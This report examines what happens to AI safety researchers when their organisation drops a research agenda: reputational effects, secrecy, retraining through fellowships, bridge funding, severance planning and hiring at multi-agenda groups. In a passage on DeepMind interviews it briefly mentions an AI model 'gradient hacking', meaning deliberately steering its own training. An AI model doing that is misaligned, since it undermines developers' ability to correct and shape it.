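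The damage could be greater when employers have a minimum standard. If a manager interviews only applicants she thinks are at least 70% likely to be capable, half of the researchers who were allowed to publish get an interview, and none of those from the secretive organization do. An employer who doesn't know about the secrecy policy might mistakenly treat a missing paper as evidence of weak research, and would then give each of that organization's researchers only a 36% chance of being capable.

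Some MIRI researchers avoided this problem. Evan Hubinger explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that when he joined in 2019, he and MIRI agreed his research was a reasonable exception and would stay public by default. He wanted to collaborate with researchers elsewhere. MIRI listed eight pieces of his public writing from 2020, and four by Abram Demski, in the same update that year that reported the failure of its main programme. It warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. An engineer on the 2017 programme might have worked just as hard as Hubinger that year and had nothing to show a new employer.

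Secrecy may also have made the research itself worse. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski argues that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he thinks this slows it down significantly. He acknowledges that some people at MIRI disagreed, and in 2018 MIRI had predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up research on net. Neither view rests on a measurement. Demski also found it hard to see how secret work could affect the world. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. This uncertainty seems to have contributed to his feeling burned out.

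A good reference can partly replace a public record, because a former colleague can vouch for a researcher's thinking without revealing what she worked on. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. It concluded that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, gives much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

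When employers rely on references, researchers whose colleagues are well known in the field benefit. If the organization was secretive, fewer people can give an informed reference, and after a wind-down some of them may be applying for the same jobs. If the best referee is the director who chose the failed agenda, an employer who has lost confidence in the director's judgement may also discount the reference.

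### Does failure count against the people who chose the agenda?

Employers also care whether a researcher can tell which ideas are worth pursuing. MATS Research calls this "research taste" and describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Someone who spent years on an agenda that failed might seem to lack it.

One failure should not change an employer's opinion much, because most ambitious research agendas probably fail. Suppose people with good judgement choose agendas that succeed 20% of the time, and people with poor judgement choose ones that succeed 10% of the time. A manager who thought there was a 60% chance that a researcher had good judgement should lower this to 57% after one failed agenda. Three independent failures in a row would lower it only to 51%, while a single success would raise it to 75%.

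A hiring manager's own view of the agenda probably affects a researcher's reputation more than the agenda's failure does. AI safety researchers disagree strongly about which agendas are useful, and some think much of their colleagues' work is close to worthless. A manager who always thought an agenda was hopeless already doubted the judgement of everyone who joined, so its closure gives her little new reason to doubt them. A manager who found the agenda promising made the same mistake, if it was one. In either case, she should hold a founder who designed the agenda more responsible than a graduate who took one of the few jobs available.

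Retractions show how reputations suffer when published work turns out to be wrong. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. After the retraction, citations to their earlier, still valid papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Other scientists seem to have lowered their opinion of the earlier work.

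Eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but there was no evidence of such a difference when it was for an honest mistake. Honest mistakes may still have hurt both groups. The study measured citations, so it can't show whether retractions made it harder for any of these scientists to get a new job.

Botelho and Chang (2023) tested hiring more directly in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*. They sent applications to 2,400 software engineering positions in the United States and randomly varied the candidate's history. Smith School of Business' *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth* describes the three profiles as a technical cofounder of a failed start-up, a technical cofounder of a successful one, and an employee of a start-up. The candidates' skills and experience were otherwise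 similar.

About 24% of non-founders got a callback, according to Botelho and Chang's appendix. Founders got 43% fewer callbacks than non-founders, and successful founders got 33% fewer than failed founders. If there were equal numbers of failed and successful founders, their callback rates would be about 16% and 11%, respectively.

Botelho and Chang conclude that recruiters worried mainly about fit and commitment, such as whether a former founder would be happy as an employee. If recruiters had treated a failed company as a sign of low ability, failed founders should have done worse than successful ones. Older firms accounted for most of the founder penalty. The experiment covers only the first screening of applications, and in Moser's *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award*, Botelho says it is unclear whether a chief executive who met the candidates would react the same way.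 He also says that founders who fail should take comfort that "there is still a market for their talent".

How a hiring manager views work on an abandoned agenda may depend on the manager's own background. Strategic Management Society's *Why big businesses struggle to hire entrepreneurs* describes a study in which 325 business undergraduates rated the résumés of founders and executives. Students who wanted to be entrepreneurs rated founders higher on competence, leadership and impact. Students are not recruiters, but a hiring manager who has led a risky research project may be similarly sympathetic to an applicant whose project failed.

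Most staff of an AI safety organization are most like the start-up employees in the hiring experiment, who did best of the three groups. However, Botelho and Chang did not compare employees of failed start-ups with those of successful ones. Their result applies more directly to a person who founded an organization around an agenda and now wants to work on someone else's.

### Why an honest negative result is different

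An honest negative result is still true after the agenda ends, and an employer can check how the researcher reached it. The paper can show that she designed a fair test, reported a disappointing answer and knew when to stop. In the invented example, it can be the strong public paper that raises the estimate to 84%. A retraction, by contrast, withdraws a claim that other people may have relied on, and a start-up can fail for many reasons that its records don't reveal, such as bad timing or a stronger competitor.

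Redwood's test of interpretability explanations gave its own field poor scores. Future employers could treat that work as evidence of care and independence, even if they had no interest in continuing the agenda.

MIRI's 2020 announcement was honest, but it was not a negative result in this sense, because it did not establish why the programme had failed. MIRI also kept the work secret, so outsiders couldn't judge it themselves. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some areas of MIRI's research, nobody outside really knows what its staff tried or why it failed. Staff were therefore associated with a failure but couldn't show what they had learned.

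Publishing a negative result may not help the researcher. Few people may read it, and some will assume that a better researcher would have made the idea work. She also has to write it up while looking for a job, after her colleagues have lost interest in the project. But an employer who does read the paper can judge her by it, which is more useful than judging her by the fact that the agenda ended.

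### Typecasting

The start-up experiment suggests that doubts about fit may hurt a researcher's prospects more than the failure of her agenda. She may be typecast, meaning that employers see her as suited to only one kind of work, whatever else she can do. Typecasting is different from losing transferable skills. A theorist might spend a year learning to run good interpretability experiments and still get offers only for theory, because that is what people know her for.

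Demski got advice to continue the same research after leaving MIRI, possibly because people who had known him for years as an agent foundations researcher found it hard to imagine him doing anything else. But the advice may just have been good, and he was interested in that research himself, so it's unclear from his case which explanation is correct.

An employer may also doubt that a specialist will stay. Someone who accepted a low salary to work on an agenda has shown how much she values it. If she applies for an evaluations job, the team's leader could reasonably wonder whether she would leave as soon as a funder revived the old agenda, especially if her mission match in the last job was strong. Botelho and Chang think recruiters had a similar concern about founders' commitment.

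Work on an abandoned agenda can help a researcher with an employer who shares her broader aim. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers at small organizations said they wanted people who cared about AI risk and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected this. These organizations can't match the salaries at large technology companies, so they look for people with other reasons to join. Three years on a failed safety agenda is good evidence of that motivation. Those years would matter less to a bank hiring a software engineer, and might even put the bank off.

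Staff of single-agenda organizations risk another kind of typecasting. MATS Research distinguishes "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda, from "connectors", who create new agendas. In a reply to a reader, it said that most organizations have one connector, the founder, and everyone else iterates. Employers may therefore assume that anyone other than the founder is an iterator. At the time of the interviews, this did little harm, because technical organizations strongly preferred iterators. But most of them expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work.

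Being known for one subject also brings opportunities. Demski's reputation in agent foundations attracted people who wanted to pay for his work and made him an obvious choice to mentor at AFFINE's seminar. A less specialized researcher would have been harder to remember and recommend. Being known for one subject becomes a problem when nobody is paying for work on it, or when the researcher no longer wants to do that work.

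### What do AI safety employers think?

The three sets of interviews and surveys of AI safety employers don't report how employers view an applicant whose previous agenda was dropped. BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers, MATS Research did 23 interviews, and 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organizations. The effect of an abandoned agenda on a researcher's reputation in this field is therefore unmeasured, and the studies of layoffs, retractions and founders can only suggest what it might be.

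These employers do agree that evidence of past work matters. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly advised applicants to make their work public to show employers that they were capable, proactive and reasonable. BlueDot Impact's example of a good research lead is a recognized expert with publications and collaborations. Someone from a secretive organization would be at a disadvantage by either standard, even if the employer had no objection to the agenda.

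Competition for junior jobs could make even a small doubt about an applicant matter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from fellowships in the field in 2026. An employer with many good applicants can reject one over a slight concern and lose very little. Experienced researchers are in a better position. MATS Research found that organizations badly needed senior people who could supervise others, so rejecting one over a dropped agenda could leave an important job unfilled.

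A researcher who gets rejected after an agenda winds down usually can't tell whether her work on it was the reason. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a researcher who later worked at Redwood recalls being told in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI then twice rejected him for an internship without an interview. None of this was related to a failed agenda, and he still made a career in the field.

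Botelho and Chang's experiment would be difficult to repeat in AI safety. Chang sent out the 2,400 applications by working 8 to 10 hours a day for a month and a half, while 80,000 Hours had just over 300 AI safety roles on its job board when it published its survey. Employers who rely on personal references would also soon discover that an applicant didn't exist. It would be more practical to ask hiring managers to rate invented résumés that differed only in whether and why the applicant's last agenda had ended, and whether she had been able to publish.

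## What do retraining and redeployment require?

Researchers whose agenda has ended are easier to place if their organization planned for that while it still had money. Redeployment means moving them to other work, inside or outside the organization. An internal move usually disrupts a researcher least, because she keeps her employer, salary and visa, and perhaps her colleagues. A job outside AI safety disrupts her most, although it may pay better than the other options.

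### Moving within the organization

A researcher who moves to a new agenda within the same organization stays on the payroll, and the main cost is slower work while she learns. For example, if twelve researchers earning $150,000 a year work at half speed for six months, the organization loses $450,000 worth of their time. An interpretability researcher who joins an evaluations team might need only a few weeks to become useful, while a theorist who has never run an experiment could need a year or more.

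Moving staff internally fails when no other project needs them, as Redwood found with its overstaffed new project in 2023. A nonprofit with one agenda may have no other project, so its staff can stay only if its leaders quickly find a new agenda.

Anthropic moved many more people in 2026. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

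The transfers followed a change of priorities, not the failure of a research agenda. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The transfers were temporary, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer, two or three months after the effort began.

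Moving to new work was easier for Anthropic's engineers than it is for most researchers after a wind-down. Much of the new work was engineering, such as retiring old infrastructure and making internal services verify each other's identity, and the engineers presumably already knew some of the systems. They also had jobs to go back to, whereas a researcher whose agenda has ended has to become good enough at the new work to do it permanently.

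The exit criteria are worth copying, though. An organization that moves someone off a dropped agenda could write down what she should be able to do after six months and what will happen if she can't. Staff at Redwood who wanted to stay got little to aim for from the discouraging talks.

### Should an organization move its staff or hire experts?

Hill and colleagues, who measured the pivot penalty, suggest that an organization entering a new area should consider hiring people with relevant expertise instead of redirecting existing staff. Their data support this best for distant moves, where the penalty was largest. Working with collaborators did not remove the penalty, so adding one expert to a team of beginners may not be enough.

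But hiring also takes time. Suppose an organization needs six months to find an expert, who then works at full speed. Over two years, it gets 1.5 years of full-speed work. An existing researcher who moves to a neighbouring agenda and works at half speed for six months, then at 90%, provides 1.6 years. If the move is more distant and the half-speed period lasts 18 months, the researcher provides only 1.2 years. The organization saves $75,000 in salary while the expert's post is empty, but four months' severance for the departing researcher takes $50,000 of that. On these invented figures, the organization should keep people for short moves and hire experts for long ones.

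Existing staff also know things that an outside expert would have to learn. People who have worked together for three years know which of their results they never fully trusted and who is likely to find the mistake in a proof. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix what they had built. Newcomers would first have had to learn how each one worked.

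This kind of knowledge is most useful when the new agenda addresses the same problem by a different method. If the organization switches from mathematics to policy, the staff will still know one another, but little of what they know about the problem will help. An organization that replaces its staff whenever it changes direction will also find it harder to persuade recruits to learn things that only it needs.

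### Taking the team elsewhere

If an agenda ended because a donor left or a director lost interest, its researchers may want to continue it together. A university or another nonprofit could take over the whole team. Unlike an internal move, this would preserve the value of their agenda-specific skills. If the idea itself failed, a transfer would only keep the team together for work that isn't worth doing.

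The new host has to pay the salaries or find someone who will. The two organizations also have to settle whether grants can move, who controls unpublished results and what happens to staff on visas. This could easily take several months even if everyone is willing. A transfer can fail because the host wants only three of the twelve people, or because its own leaders later lose faith in the agenda. None of the AI safety teams in the earlier cases moved intact to an existing organization, so it is hard to say how often such transfers work.

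A team can instead leave to form its own organization under fiscal sponsorship. METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, according to Transformer. METR shows that a project can become independent, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the parent organization has lost confidence in the work, as MIRI had when it rejected sponsorship for its Agent Foundations team.

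A fiscal sponsor usually takes a share of the money it handles. At a hypothetical rate of 8%, a group with a $3 million budget would pay $240,000 a year, or 1.6 researchers' salaries. Some researchers would also have to spend much of their time raising money and managing people. The sponsorship agreement might take only weeks, but the team still needs donors. If donors take five months to decide and the old salaries stop after three, the researchers go at least two months without pay even if their application succeeds. A spin-out can also fail because the researchers can't agree on a leader or a plan. Such disagreement made it harder for AFFINE to become a home for the former MIRI team.

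### Bridge funding for individuals

Bridge funding supports a researcher between jobs. Six months at $150,000 a year costs $75,000. The funding lets her continue doing research, though without her former team. She might use the time to finish a paper, which is especially valuable if her last employer kept its work secret and she has little else to show.

Donors can probably approve a grant to one person faster than a grant to a new organization, but it still takes time. Even Demski had nothing secured a little over a month after he left MIRI.

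A bridge grant fails if it doesn't lead to a position. During a six-month grant, an interpretability researcher can apply to several employers, while a theorist may have to spend the last two months applying for another grant. Donors could ask a theorist at the start what she will do if she can't find a job in her subject, and include money for some retraining in the grant.

### Fellowships as retraining

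A fellowship gives a researcher a mentor and a new subject, but she usually has to give up her old agenda and her seniority. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* welcomes all levels of experience and requires no background in AI safety, so mid-career researchers can apply, but few applicants are accepted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. At that rate, twelve researchers who lost their jobs together would get fewer than one offer between them on average.

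Experienced researchers should do better than average, but part of MATS's scoring penalizes people who change fields. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the projects the applicant was applying for, by 0.85 for adjacent experience, and by 0.60 for distant experience.

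A hypothetical theorist who scores 9 out of 10 for research, 5 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills would get 7.3 with directly relevant experience, but 5.5 as a distant applicant. A hypothetical recent graduate who scores 6, 7 and 7 and has directly relevant experience would get 6.5, which ranks above the theorist's score as a distant applicant. MATS has good reason to prefer people who can produce research in twelve weeks, but this makes the programme hardest to enter for the people who most need retraining.

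It is unclear how many mid-career researchers apply to MATS. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education fell from 28% in the cohort before summer 2026 to 8% that summer. But the education levels recorded for that summer add up to only 75%, so missing answers could explain much of the drop.

The stipends differ a great deal. A researcher on $150,000 a year earns about $2,900 a week.

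| Fellowship | Length | Stipend per week |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 |
| Anthropic's fellowship, 2026 | Four months | $3,850 |

MATS also paid for its summer fellows' housing, meals and travel, so the cut in living standards is smaller than the stipend suggests. Anthropic's fellowship had cohorts starting in May and July 2026 and accepted people regardless of previous experience. Fellows work on an empirical project meant to produce something public, and over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. That could suit someone leaving a secretive organization, provided she can already do empirical work or learn it quickly.

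The MATS fellowship lasts twelve weeks, which is too short for most theorists to become good experimentalists. Each fellow does an independent project and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus help from a research manager. About 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, for which MATS advertised $7,680 a month in its call for autumn 2026. With the extension, retraining takes roughly 9 to 15 months. MATS organizes its projects around mentors' research agendas, so a fellow who has just lost one agenda may spend that time specializing in another.

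Completing the programme does not guarantee a job. MATS reported that of the 36 people in a 2024 extension cohort, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17% had not found a job by that December. About a third were doing independent research, which may well have meant depending on another temporary grant.

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra and says more than 80% of the fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Programmes like Astra choose people who already have good prospects, so their placement rates don't show how much the training helped.

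*Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a survey in which 32 alumni said the programme improved their skills, 30 said it strengthened their résumé, 24 said it gave them professional connections and 21 said it gave them a reference from their mentor. A displaced researcher may already have a good résumé and plenty of contacts, but if employers see her only as a theorist, the most useful thing she gets from retraining could be a reference from someone who has watched her run experiments.

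The better evidence on the effect of retraining itself comes from workers outside AI safety. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) linked college transcripts to earnings records for people in Washington State who had lost jobs in the early 1990s. It estimated that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The estimated gains from technical, mathematics and science courses were about 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses had little or no effect. The workers chose whether to study, so some of the gain may reflect who enrolled.

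Even the largest of these gains would make up only part of a specialist's loss. In the earlier example, the specialist was worth 6.8 to her old employer and 2.6 elsewhere. A 29% increase would raise the second figure to about 3.4, half of the first. A fellowship might do more for an AI researcher than a year of college courses did for these workers, since it also provides a mentor and contacts. But nobody has made a similar comparison for alignment researchers.

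### Taking a job outside safety

An ordinary technology job may be the quickest and best-paid option for someone who programs well. She keeps using her general skills, but she loses regular contact with AI safety and no longer works on the problem she had accepted a lower salary to work on. Theorists will probably take longer to find a job.

This option fails if the job teaches her little, or if her knowledge is out of date when she wants to return to AI safety. A well-chosen job can make returning easier. If two years of commercial machine learning raised our theorist's technical score from 5 to 8 and made her experience adjacent instead of distant, her MATS score would rise from 5.5 to about 7.7, well above the graduate's. Her former employer can help with little effort by clearing some of her unpublished work for release, so she has something to show while she is away.

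### When should leaders tell the staff?

Researchers who want to retrain need to hear about a wind-down early. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 programme on 7 June and started it on 28 September. For its winter programme, the gap between deadline and start is more than four months. Applications for the summer 2026 programme closed on 18 January. A researcher who learned the next day that her agenda was ending would have had to wait more than eight months to join MATS in the autumn. Four months of severance pay would have run out in May.

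Warning researchers early that their agenda may be dropped can end an agenda that might have survived. Suppose a team of twelve needs at least nine people to continue. If each researcher has a 20% chance of leaving after the warning, independently of the others, there is about a 21% chance that the team loses four or more people and has to stop. If each has a 40% chance, the risk is about 77%. The true risk is probably higher in both cases, because people stay partly for their colleagues, so each departure makes the others more likely to leave.

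If the leaders keep quiet about their doubts, the work continues, but staff may turn down other jobs, renew leases and spend more months learning skills that are useful only for this agenda. If they later find out how long the leaders had been in doubt, they will have good reason to distrust the next reassurance.

Retention pay, a bonus for staying until a certain date, can make it safer for an organization to warn researchers early that its agenda may end. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, and that each researcher would then be out of work for three months and lose $37,500. Waiting for the decision costs each researcher $18,750 on average. A $20,000 bonus for everyone still there on the decision date would cover that loss and cost the organization $240,000 for 12 researchers.

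The organization could instead promise everyone three months' pay if the agenda ends. This would cost $450,000 if it ends and nothing if it continues, or $225,000 on average, and the money would go only to people who lose their jobs. A retention bonus is the better choice if the staff doubt that the organization will still have $450,000 when the agenda ends. The bonus should not depend on the agenda surviving, because researchers could earn more by making their results look better than they are.

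A long notice period costs about the same as severance pay of the same length, but the researcher is still employed while she looks for work. This matters a lot if her visa depends on the job. She also has time to write up her results, and the organization can still ask her to explain her code. The arrangement works badly if her employer still expects a full week's research, so that she has to apply for jobs at night.

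Leaders can also set review dates in advance. If they decide every June and December whether to continue, using criteria they have already written down, a review alarms people less because it happens whether or not anyone has doubts. They can schedule the decision several weeks before the next fellowship deadline. But leaders may change their minds between reviews, as Shlegeris began to do during a week's break from a bootcamp. A rule could require them to hold the review early once they think the agenda is more likely to end than to continue, though only they would know when that was.

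### What would four months of support cost?

Twelve researchers at $150,000 each cost $1.8 million a year, so supporting them all for four months costs $600,000, or 20% of a $3 million annual budget. If payroll taxes and benefits add a fifth to salaries, the cost is $720,000, or 24%. If the agenda is ending because a large donor left and the budget has halved, even the original $600,000 is 40% of what remains. An organization probably won't be able to find the money if it waits until then.

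The organization could set aside 5% of its budget, or $150,000, each year from the start. That is enough to employ one more researcher for a year or support all twelve for a month. The fund would take four years to reach its $600,000 target, but Superalignment lasted less than one year and Redwood dropped two agendas in about two years. A new organization should therefore try to raise the full amount with its first large grant, which would add 6.7% to a three-year budget of $9 million.

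If the agenda continues, the money is still there for whoever needs it later. Some donors may dislike paying for a fund that sits unused, and a director who hopes to rescue the agenda will be tempted to spend it on four more months of research. The board can guard against that temptation by keeping the fund separate and deciding in advance when it can be spent.

Giving everyone four months is simple but may not be the best use of the money. If half the team are programmers who need about two months to find work and half are theorists who need six, the same $600,000 covers each group's search. The programmers might reasonably object if they first heard of this arrangement during a wind-down, so the organization should include it in job offers.

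## How do groups without a single headline agenda recruit?

A multi-agenda organization can often move a researcher to another project when hers ends. But it can't attract applicants by promising that everyone will work on the method they believe in, so it has to offer them something else. It also can't judge them by whether they share one theory.

### What do they offer?

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2022, advertises the variety of its research. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it distinguished itself from AI safety labs that "take a bet on a single research direction", and it repeated the comparison in a later job advertisement, *Research Scientist*. It explores several directions at once and expands the most promising ones. In a newer advertisement, also called *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI says its technical staff work in "pods", teams that keep their structure while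 moving between projects. Recruits join a pod that suits their interests and can propose new directions. They also get coaching from engineers and time to study.

Researchers in Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team have even more freedom. The team works on severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and its subjects include interpretability. In a 2025 hiring post, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote that members generally choose their own projects, but they have to convince him that a project could plausibly make a difference and find enough colleagues to work on it. He guessed that his own views drive about half of the team's priorities, calling this a "completely made up number". A researcher whose ideas he finds unpromising therefore has less freedom than the rule suggests.

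Access to models and computing power can attract researchers whatever agenda they prefer. Google DeepMind offers its most advanced models, information about how it made them, and a lot of compute. Shah wrote in 2025 that compute wasn't holding back any of the team's projects. He estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. On its *Careers* page, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) promises access to several companies' models before release and the freedom to pursue "research bets without product pressure".

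These employers also pay fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offers American recruits $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity. FAR.AI offers scientists $120,000 to $190,000. UK AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension and gives staff five days a year for learning and money for courses. Its technical staff receive part of their pay as an allowance on top of base salary, so the pension contribution is less than 28.97% of their total pay.

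Some recruits join to work with particular colleagues, which is also a bet, because those colleagues may leave. UK AISI's page quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal on how exciting the work is, and labels them as the former chief scientist and former research director. Someone who joined to work with either of them may have found the job much less attractive after he left, even though the institute and its research continued.

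Broad groups still recruit on a mission, but the mission concerns the problem more than the method. In its 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind looks for people who believe that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. The team acknowledges that its members disagree significantly about the best plan. UK AISI wants "pragmatists" who pursue work that affects decisions and drop work that doesn't. People who like that description will probably cope better when a project ends than people who joined to work on one theory.

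### How do they choose people?

Shah's 2025 post told applicants that they did not need to have read hundreds of alignment papers and posts, or to have an agenda for solving alignment. As an example, he said interviewers might ask whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack", or deliberately influence its own training, if it learned how that training worked. The question has no correct answer, and candidates may ask what the term means. Interviewers want to see how they think about a confusing problem. At an organization with one theory, the same question could easily become a test of whether the candidate holds the usual view.

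The formal requirements are also general. In a July 2026 advertisement for a safety engineer in London, Google DeepMind asks for a degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine learning work, and experience with research teams. It lists safety research only as a preference. After a short screening interview, a fairly small number of candidates have about four more interviews. They may use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews, and the team expects that most people who refuse to use them will fail. A final set of interviews matches the candidate to a team. UK AISI asks technical applicants for a short written statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews.

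FAR.AI relies more on watching people work. Under its newer advertisement, applicants for scientist roles take a 72-minute programming test, have two interviews and then do a paid work trial of up to a week. MIRI's recruiting workshops were about as long as the trial but gave both sides more chance to discuss ideas. A work trial shows whether someone can produce something useful with unfamiliar colleagues, and a candidate who doubts the project can still do well.

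For senior jobs, FAR.AI also tests judgement about which projects to pursue. Applicants for its Research Lead job, advertised in 2026 at $170,000 to $270,000, submit a research direction and explain how it could change what companies or governments do. They can bring either a finished agenda or a strong record and a subject they would turn into an agenda in their first months. Candidates who advance give a talk to the research staff, do a five-day paid trial and provide references. FAR.AI estimates that the whole process takes about 50 hours over four to six weeks. A researcher who has just lost her job and applies to four employers like this would spend about 200 hours, or five full working weeks, though much of that time would be paid.

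It is unclear how well these tests predict good research. Some employers interviewed by MATS Research in late 2025 found even three-month fellowship projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well under close supervision. A one-week trial can't distinguish them either. Yet some employers wanted trials of only four weeks, because they could then assess four or five times as many people and find out who fits in. Short trials seem better for choosing people to carry out a project than for choosing people to decide what it should be.

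### Which kinds of researcher do safety teams want?

In early 2024, MATS Research conducted 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders, funders and others in the field. Besides the iterators and connectors described earlier, it identified "amplifiers", who know enough to do useful research but are best at communicating and managing people and projects. The table shows which kinds of people the interviewees wanted most.

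| Type of employer | First priority | Next priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Small organizations usually already had a connector in their founder and rarely wanted another. Safety teams at large companies had a backlog of experiments to run, so a skilled newcomer could be useful without bringing an agenda. Universities also mainly wanted iterators, but valued connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did. When asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good".

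A multi-agenda organization is one of the few places where a connector who isn't a founder can work. FAR.AI's advertisement for research leads includes a "Bring Your Own Agenda" option for senior people whose ideas don't fit its planned pods. Applicants must also want to lead a team, and FAR.AI may have trouble finding people who can both develop an agenda and lead. Several of MATS's interviewees thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise.

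The shortage of supervisors that employers described in 2025 also affects junior hiring, because an organization that can't train juniors has to hire people who need little guidance. AI tools may make this worse, because beginners often accept badly designed code that experienced engineers would notice. When a reader asked, MATS Research had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, though the 2025 study's author thought the three categories were still useful. Both studies rely on impressions from interviews with people MATS chose, so the rankings are a rough guide.

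### Can people with no prior agenda do the work?

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tested whether consulting firms could do technical safety research. They approached 97 companies, including 57 that were not on their own list of machine learning consultancies. They reached 47 and received 20 applications. Twelve applicants withdrew or were unsuccessful, leaving eight firms for a three-day trial in July and August 2025.

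Each firm supplied the equivalent of two full-time people to take a published method for making a model forget selected information, build it into an existing research codebase and report the results. Two machine learning researchers scored the work, mainly for correctness and experimental rigour. Three firms scored over 90% and received a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and received a conditional recommendation. The other three failed.

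Two of the firms worked for free, and the rest charged between $45 and $350 an hour. At eight hours a day, the trial would cost $2,160 at the lowest paid rate and $16,800 at the highest. That is cheap compared with hiring someone for a year and finding they can't do the work.

The results show that people can carry out a difficult safety experiment without first joining a safety agenda, but not how common such people are. Five successes out of eight is 63%, but even if the eight firms were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%. The sample was far from random, since the firms had passed an application process and each could choose its best people for the trial. Only 5% of the 97 firms received any kind of recommendation, though many of the others never replied and might have done well.

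The study had no comparison group of safety researchers, but Schons and colleagues gave the task to two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which failed all 16 runs with scores of 30% to 40%. Those models are more than a year old, so the result provides little evidence about whether a current AI system could replace the consultants.

Schons and colleagues also estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 403 consultancies with nearly 3.3 million staff employ about 1,100 people with strong machine learning research skills, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. When they applied the same method to Anthropic, they estimated only 9 such people among 2,000 employees. They call this implausibly low and attribute it partly to assumptions they had set for consultancies. The consultancy estimate is therefore very uncertain.

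Even the highly competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results and take responsibility for the research direction. An organization could use consultants as iterators but would still need a connector to direct them. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, experienced professionals described entering the field as the most complicated career move they had made. A contract is an easy way in for consultants because a clear task lets them avoid most of that difficulty. However, they may leave as soon as the contract ends.

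### What does breadth cost?

Organizations with broad agendas have more trouble telling which applicants are committed, since almost anyone can claim to care about AI safety. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in the late-2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast *Full-Stack AI Safety* that AI-written spam applications had increased so much that FAR.AI had to use AI for early screening. He suggested that employers might respond with more work trials, more hiring through personal networks, or a one-dollar application fee. Hiring through personal networks would bring back the insularity that a broad organization might hope to avoid.

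Google DeepMind finds it hard to judge commitment from a CV, so it asks applicants for a paragraph in "simple blunt language" on why they want the job, and a person reads it. It also describes how it differs from other companies' safety teams in approach, partly to attract people who like its approach. For example, it prefers producing evidence on disputed questions over advocacy.

A broad employer may have to pay more if recruits can't work on the method they prefer. Our invented researcher would want $200,000 a year to work on an assigned method she didn't care about, but might accept $150,000 if she could choose her project. Letting her choose can therefore save the employer money, as long as it has a project she wants.

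The pitch is also harder to understand. Gleave admitted that outsiders sometimes find FAR.AI "a bit confusing", and that organizations with one niche can be much more focused. He replied that a specialist group often develops an idea and then finds nobody to take it further. FAR.AI wants to do the early research, test it on large models and then persuade companies and governments to adopt it. This is a good argument for covering several stages of one agenda, but it does not explain why one organization should have several agendas. A better argument for having several is that it is uncertain which will work.

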